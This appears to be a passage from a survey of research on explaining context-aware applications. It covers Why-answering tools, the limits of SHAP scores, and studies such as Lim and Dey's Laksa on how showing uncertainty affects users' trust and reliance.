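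### Earlier systems that answer "why"

The Whyline, a debugging tool by Amy Ko and Brad Myers, lets programmers ask why their program did or didn't do something and finds the answer by tracing the program's execution. Crystal lets users ask similar Why questions in ordinary desktop software, such as a word processor. As Vermeulen and colleagues point out, Crystal assumes everything happens on one machine, with a record of the user's commands in memory. But a context-aware application often depends on several devices and may act without any command.

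PervasiveCrystal, their own system for rooms full of sensors, traces causes from one rule to the next. When the museum's lights go out, it explains that this happened because a film started, and that the film started because a camera sensed motion. The visitor can undo the action from the same window. All five participants in a pilot study found the causes of events in three tasks, although four had programming experience. The Intelligibility Toolkit offers more types of explanation and covers learned models, but its algorithms explain one decision at a time. PervasiveCrystal's approach is more useful when rules trigger each other in a chain.

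Todd Kulesza and colleagues had already explained a naive Bayes classifier in an email sorter that answered Why and Why Not questions. Lim and Dey's contribution was a common interface for explaining several models, which let developers change the model without redesigning the questions.

### SHAP and the limits of contribution scores

The best-known later method, SHAP, also gives each input a score and makes the scores add up, but it works with any model. It uses Shapley values, which game theorists devised to divide a team's winnings among its players, and treats the inputs as the players. An input's score is a weighted average of how much the expected output changes when SHAP adds that input to each subset of the others. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that, given suitable choices of baseline and of how to value a subset, these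 are the only additive scores with certain desirable properties. Computing them exactly is intractable in general.

For naive Bayes, the two methods are nearly the same. If SHAP were used to explain g, with missing inputs filled in from a sample of background data, each input's score would be its feature term minus the average of that term over the sample. The toolkit takes the terms directly from the classifier, so it needs no sample.

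SHAP scores can be badly misleading when inputs interact. Létoffé and colleagues give an example of a small tree with two inputs, each 0 or 1. If the first input is 1, the output is 1. If the first is 0, the output is 1.5 when the second is 1 and −0.5 when the second is 0. When both inputs are 1, the first alone determines the output, but its SHAP score is zero. Learning its value raises the expected output by 0.25 if the second input is still unknown and lowers it by 0.25 if the second is known, so the changes cancel. The second input makes no difference in this case but scores 0.25. A trace from the toolkit would contain only the correct condition, that the first input is 1.

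Approximation adds further errors. In tests on a type of neural network, *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026) found that 47% of the inputs SHAP marked as relevant had only zero-weight connections to the network's hidden layer, so they could not have affected its output. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) reran SHAP on the same model and case with different background samples. For one confident prediction in a credit dataset, two runs shared none of their top three factors, so an applicant who wanted to improve her chances would have got different advice from each.

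More computation can reduce that variation, but it can't remove the instability caused by correlated inputs. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of them can be complete, faithful to the model and stable when the model is retrained. Rankings were unstable in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. Averaging over many retrained models restores stability, but correlated inputs may then tie.

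Standard naive Bayes training is deterministic, so retraining on the same data gives the same evidence scores. The classifier counts correlated inputs twice, and the toolkit's explanation accurately includes this double-counted evidence. Developers who use ensembles or neural networks for better accuracy lose the traces and exact evidence terms that the toolkit relies on, and SHAP's scores are a much less dependable substitute.

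## When do explanations help or harm users of an uncertain application?

An accurate explanation can reveal that an application was close to guessing. Suppose the muting phone silences itself during a real meeting, but with only 55% certainty that one is taking place. Its owner might have been pleased with it if she hadn't seen that figure. When Lim and Dey studied this problem in 2011, earlier experiments had produced conflicting results on whether showing uncertainty helps people.

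### The disagreement before 2011

In *Evaluating the Effects of Displaying Uncertainty in Context-Aware Applications*, Antifakos, Schwaninger and Schiele (2004) tested an imperfect memory aid. Twenty-four students saw ten numbers between 1 and 20 for up to 3.2 seconds, then had to pick them out from all twenty. The computer offered a tip by marking each correct number in red with probability p and each wrong one with probability 1 − p, where p was 0.6, 0.75 or 0.9. Since half of the twenty numbers were correct, p was also the chance that a marked number was correct. In half of the trials, the students could see how good the tip was.

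They found more of the correct numbers when they could see this, especially when the tip was good. The number of wrong picks did not change significantly overall.

One group gained a point for each correct number and lost two for each wrong one, so it mattered how reliable a tip was. If a marked number had probability p of being correct, a student who had seen nothing of the list would gain p − 2(1 − p) points on average by picking it, which is positive only if p is above two thirds. She should therefore have followed the tips at 0.75 and 0.9 and ignored those at 0.6, but she could do so only if she could tell them apart.

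In a second experiment, ten students packed numbered sensor devices into a box while a system guessed which set they were packing. They also got more right when they saw the system's uncertainty. In both experiments, however, the quality of the tips stayed the same for a whole block of trials when students could see it, but varied from trial to trial when they couldn't. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from working with a steadier aid.

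In *Towards Improving Trust in Context-Aware Systems by Displaying System Confidence*, Antifakos, Kern and colleagues (2005) studied a phone that chose its own ring setting, much like the one that mutes itself. They showed 14 students short videos of everyday situations, such as attending a lecture or buying chewing gum at a kiosk, and asked them to rate whether they would check the setting. The students were less inclined to check when the phone displayed a confidence of 70% or 90% than when it displayed none, but not when it displayed 50%. The researchers inferred that people assume a confidence above 50% when they see no figure.

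Rukzio and colleagues found in 2006 that people took slightly longer and made slightly more errors with a version of a phone application that displayed its confidence than with one that didn't. The application filled in web forms with the owner's stored details, using rules that estimated how likely each value was to belong in each field.

Differences between the tasks may explain the disagreement. The students with the memory aid could not look up the numbers they had forgotten, so knowing the quality of the tip was valuable to them. A person filling in a form can see that her surname is in the address field, so a confidence figure gives her more to read but little useful information.

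### Certainty and appropriateness in the 2011 study

Lim and Dey's 2011 experiment was a large controlled study of two applications, one that sensed location and one that recognised sounds. They examined how explanations affected people's understanding and impressions of the applications, depending on how certain the application was and whether it behaved appropriately. They suspected that explanations might do harm when an application was very uncertain.

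Explanations helped when the application's certainty was high, but they harmed people's impressions when it behaved appropriately while displaying low certainty. In *Show or Suppress?*, Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021) describe this result as a loss of trust when an application shows high uncertainty, even if its behaviour is correct. The result also supports what Lim and Dey had suspected about low figures in their survey.

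An invented example shows how often each combination of certainty and appropriateness might arise. Suppose the muting phone makes 100 decisions, 80 at 95% certainty and 20 at 60%. Suppose also that these percentages are accurate and that a correct inference always leads to appropriate behaviour.

| | Appropriate | Inappropriate |
|---|---|---|
| High certainty (95%) | 76 decisions | 4 decisions |
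| Low certainty (60%) | 12 decisions | 8 decisions |

In the 76 cases at the top left, an explanation confirms what the owner has already seen and gives her reason to expect the same next time. It is unlikely to do harm.

The four confident mistakes are more awkward. Showing 95% beside an obvious error makes the phone look overconfident, even though an accurate 95% allows for one error in twenty. If the owner can't see the error, she may accept it because the figure is high. A Why answer could be more useful here than the percentage because she can act on it.

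For the eight uncertain mistakes, the low figure gives the owner a reason to check, and it may make her more forgiving of the phone if she finds the mistake before she sees the figure. The remaining 12 decisions are the ones where Lim and Dey found harm, because the phone did what she wanted and the explanation made it look worse.

### Is a lower opinion a harm?

Whether lowering the owner's opinion of the phone is harmful depends on how reliable the phone is. If she sees only that it muted itself during her meeting, she may assume that it reliably detects meetings. A low certainty figure would then lower an opinion that was too high. Trust is warranted when it matches the application's reliability. Antifakos and colleagues took this idea from the automation researcher Muir, who argued that people use an automated system best when their trust has adapted to its trustworthiness.

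In the example, eight of the phone's 12 mistakes occur at low certainty. If the owner checks the phone only when it shows low certainty, she will check 20 decisions out of 100 and catch two thirds of the mistakes. The phone will be right in the other 12 checks, and she may like it a little less after each one. She is still better off than with a phone that hides its uncertainty, but a questionnaire about her impressions would measure only her irritation and miss this benefit.

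This defence has a limit. The 12 correct decisions made at 60% certainty were not pure luck, since the phone was right more often than wrong at that level. If the low figures annoyed the owner into switching the feature off, she would lose 88 good decisions to avoid 12 bad ones. Figures that were too low would also do harm, because she would trust the phone less than its accuracy justified. Impressions matter to developers too, because people tend to abandon software they dislike.

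To show that explanations harm users in the way that matters most to them, a study would have to record when users overrode the application and whether they were right to. Users' ratings of the application don't show whether they have become suitably careful or have given up on a useful tool.

Wang and colleagues later studied a different kind of uncertainty, in the measurements a model receives. Their participants judged wines with an AI system that showed how much each chemical measurement added to or subtracted from a quality score. One version also showed the uncertainty in each contribution. Another reduced the contributions of uncertain measurements, shifted weight to the others, and let people compare the result with the original version.

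The analysis covered 131 people. Displaying the uncertainty increased the time they spent per wine from 15.3 to 18.3 seconds, but did not significantly lower their trust. Reducing the uncertain contributions raised average trust from 1.35 to 1.92, on a scale where 1 meant "slightly agree" and 2 meant "agree".

When the system displayed uncertainty, participants who were less comfortable with uncertainty gave scores that differed from the system's by 3.58 points, compared with 2.11 points for the others, a difference the averages don't show. Displaying uncertainty may therefore suit some users but put off others.

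The researchers chose cases on which the system performed well, so trusting it more was the right response. They left inappropriate system behaviour for later work, partly because people need feedback over many trials to learn when to trust a system. The rise in trust therefore doesn't show that people would have noticed if the system had been wrong. Making an explanation look more certain could also make a bad prediction more persuasive.

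### Laksa

With Laksa, Lim and Dey could observe people investigating an application's mistakes. *Design of an Intelligible Mobile Context-Aware Application* (2011) describes Laksa, which shares its user's availability with friends, family and coworkers. Rules set the user's status to available, semi-available or unavailable, based on six contexts: place, motion, sound, the phone's ringer setting, the calendar, and who is asking. A user can therefore be available to her sister but unavailable to a coworker at the same time.

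Laksa has to infer the first three of these from sensors, and it presents each one differently.

| Context | How Laksa shows certainty | How it pictures the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Distance error and number of Wi-Fi access points detected | A map with one circle for the user's estimated location and another for the named place |
| Motion | A percentage | A drawing of the phone, with lines marking the limits set by the decision tree |
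| Sound | A percentage | Pan pipes that show pitch, and a bar chart of the evidence for and against each sound |

Lim and Dey also replaced technical terms, changing "spectral entropy" to "pitch pureness", and left out some sound features that they thought were too hard to explain.

Lim and Dey recruited 13 people for a think-aloud study, in which participants voice their thoughts as they work. One left after the training scenario. The other 12 went to places around a university campus, where they looked for a library book or rode an exercise bike. They then used Laksa's explanations to work out what it had done. The phone's data came from earlier recordings, which let the researchers control Laksa's mistakes. Sessions lasted two and a half hours on average.

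In one scenario, Laksa reported that a friend was at the office listening to music, when he was talking in a meeting. One participant accepted "music" because its certainty was 93%, and was confused when it turned out to be wrong. Another looked at the bar chart for the same inference. Almost all of the evidence favoured music, but the fluctuation in pitch strongly favoured talking, which gave her a specific reason to doubt the result that a high percentage could not provide.

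Percentages misled people in another way. One participant squatted to reach a low library shelf, then checked whether Laksa had recognised the movement. Laksa gave 67% for standing and 33% for cycling, and he reasoned that squatting was a bit like both. A classifier divides its certainty among the activities it has learned, so the figures can add up to 100% even when none of those activities is right.

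The library scenario also showed that the same explanation can improve one person's opinion of an application and worsen another's. The participant's phone rang loudly because Laksa had wrongly located her in a nearby office. Some people first blamed themselves for not silencing the phone, and some blamed the coworker who called. Once they saw that Laksa had shown the wrong status, they all blamed Laksa. After reading that the cause was imprecise location sensing, three participants forgave Laksa because they saw that the task was difficult. Two others judged it more harshly because they wrongly expected indoor positioning to be as precise as satellite navigation outdoors. Lim and Dey call explanations a "double-edged sword" because users may learn from them either that a situation is hard or that the application is incompetent.

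Participants often chose unhelpful explanations or misread them. One participant asked a How To question to find out why Laksa had not shown the status she expected, and read that she would have to be in the library. She thought this meant Laksa had located her there, so she missed the error. A Why Not explanation would have shown the one condition that failed, but some participants avoided Why Not explanations, and one complained about their "excessive use of negatives".

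Many participants also found the explanations too long. Those for availability contained up to nine reasons, but most participants paid attention to only one to three features of a motion or sound. Several preferred the certainty figure because it was a single number. This is a problem for designers because the certainty figure, though easiest to read, also led a participant to accept the false inference of music.

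Lim and Dey (2013), in *Evaluating Intelligibility Usage and Usefulness in a Context-Aware Application*, examined how much people use these explanations and what they gain from them. Lim's doctoral thesis, *Improving Understanding and Trust with Intelligibility in Context-Aware Applications* (2012), had concluded that people are willing to use well-designed explanations, and that these can improve both understanding and trust. But Wang and colleagues, reviewing Lim and Dey's research on how people used the different question types, noted that users had spent little time on explanations. An uncertain application may therefore have only a few seconds to show users why they should be careful.

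### Stated confidence and reliance on current AI

An experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) separated certainty from correctness, as Lim and Dey had separated certainty from appropriateness. About 200 people made decisions with advice from an AI system that could be right or wrong, and either certain or uncertain. One group saw explanations of the system's uncertainty, another saw explanations of its verdict, and a third saw no explanations.

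People's confidence in their own decisions averaged about 5.9 out of 7 when the system's certainty was high, and between 5.5 and 5.7, depending on the group, when it was low. Whether the advice was correct made a smaller difference, and people who received wrong advice still reported confidence of around 5.7. The explanations had no significant effect on confidence or on how much people said they relied on the system.

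This agrees with the 2011 result that high certainty made people feel better and low certainty made them feel worse, but it does not support the idea that adding explanations changes people's impressions. Difficulty may also explain part of the effect of certainty, because questions that leave an AI system uncertain are often hard for people too.

Other experiments have looked at what people do rather than how confident they feel in a decision. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and AI systems answering questions together, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched answers. Its influence depended substantially on the quality of the explanation. A low confidence figure may therefore worsen people's impressions of an application much more than it changes their choices.

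Even when people respond to confidence, their decisions may not improve. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people accepted recommendations more often when the AI's confidence was high. Their decisions were no better, because they also struggled with the cases the AI was uncertain about. By contrast, the owner of a phone that mutes itself knows whether she is in a meeting, so a low confidence figure can prompt her to recognise and correct a mistake.

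The same review reports that hedged wording made people less likely to accept an AI's answers but no more accurate in judging them. This is closer to a real harm than the lower impressions reported in 2011. The review also cites Rechkemmer and Yin, who found that the accuracy people observed in a model affected whether they accepted its answers more than its stated confidence did. If that holds for context-aware applications, a low certainty figure should matter most in the first weeks, before users have seen how often the application is right.
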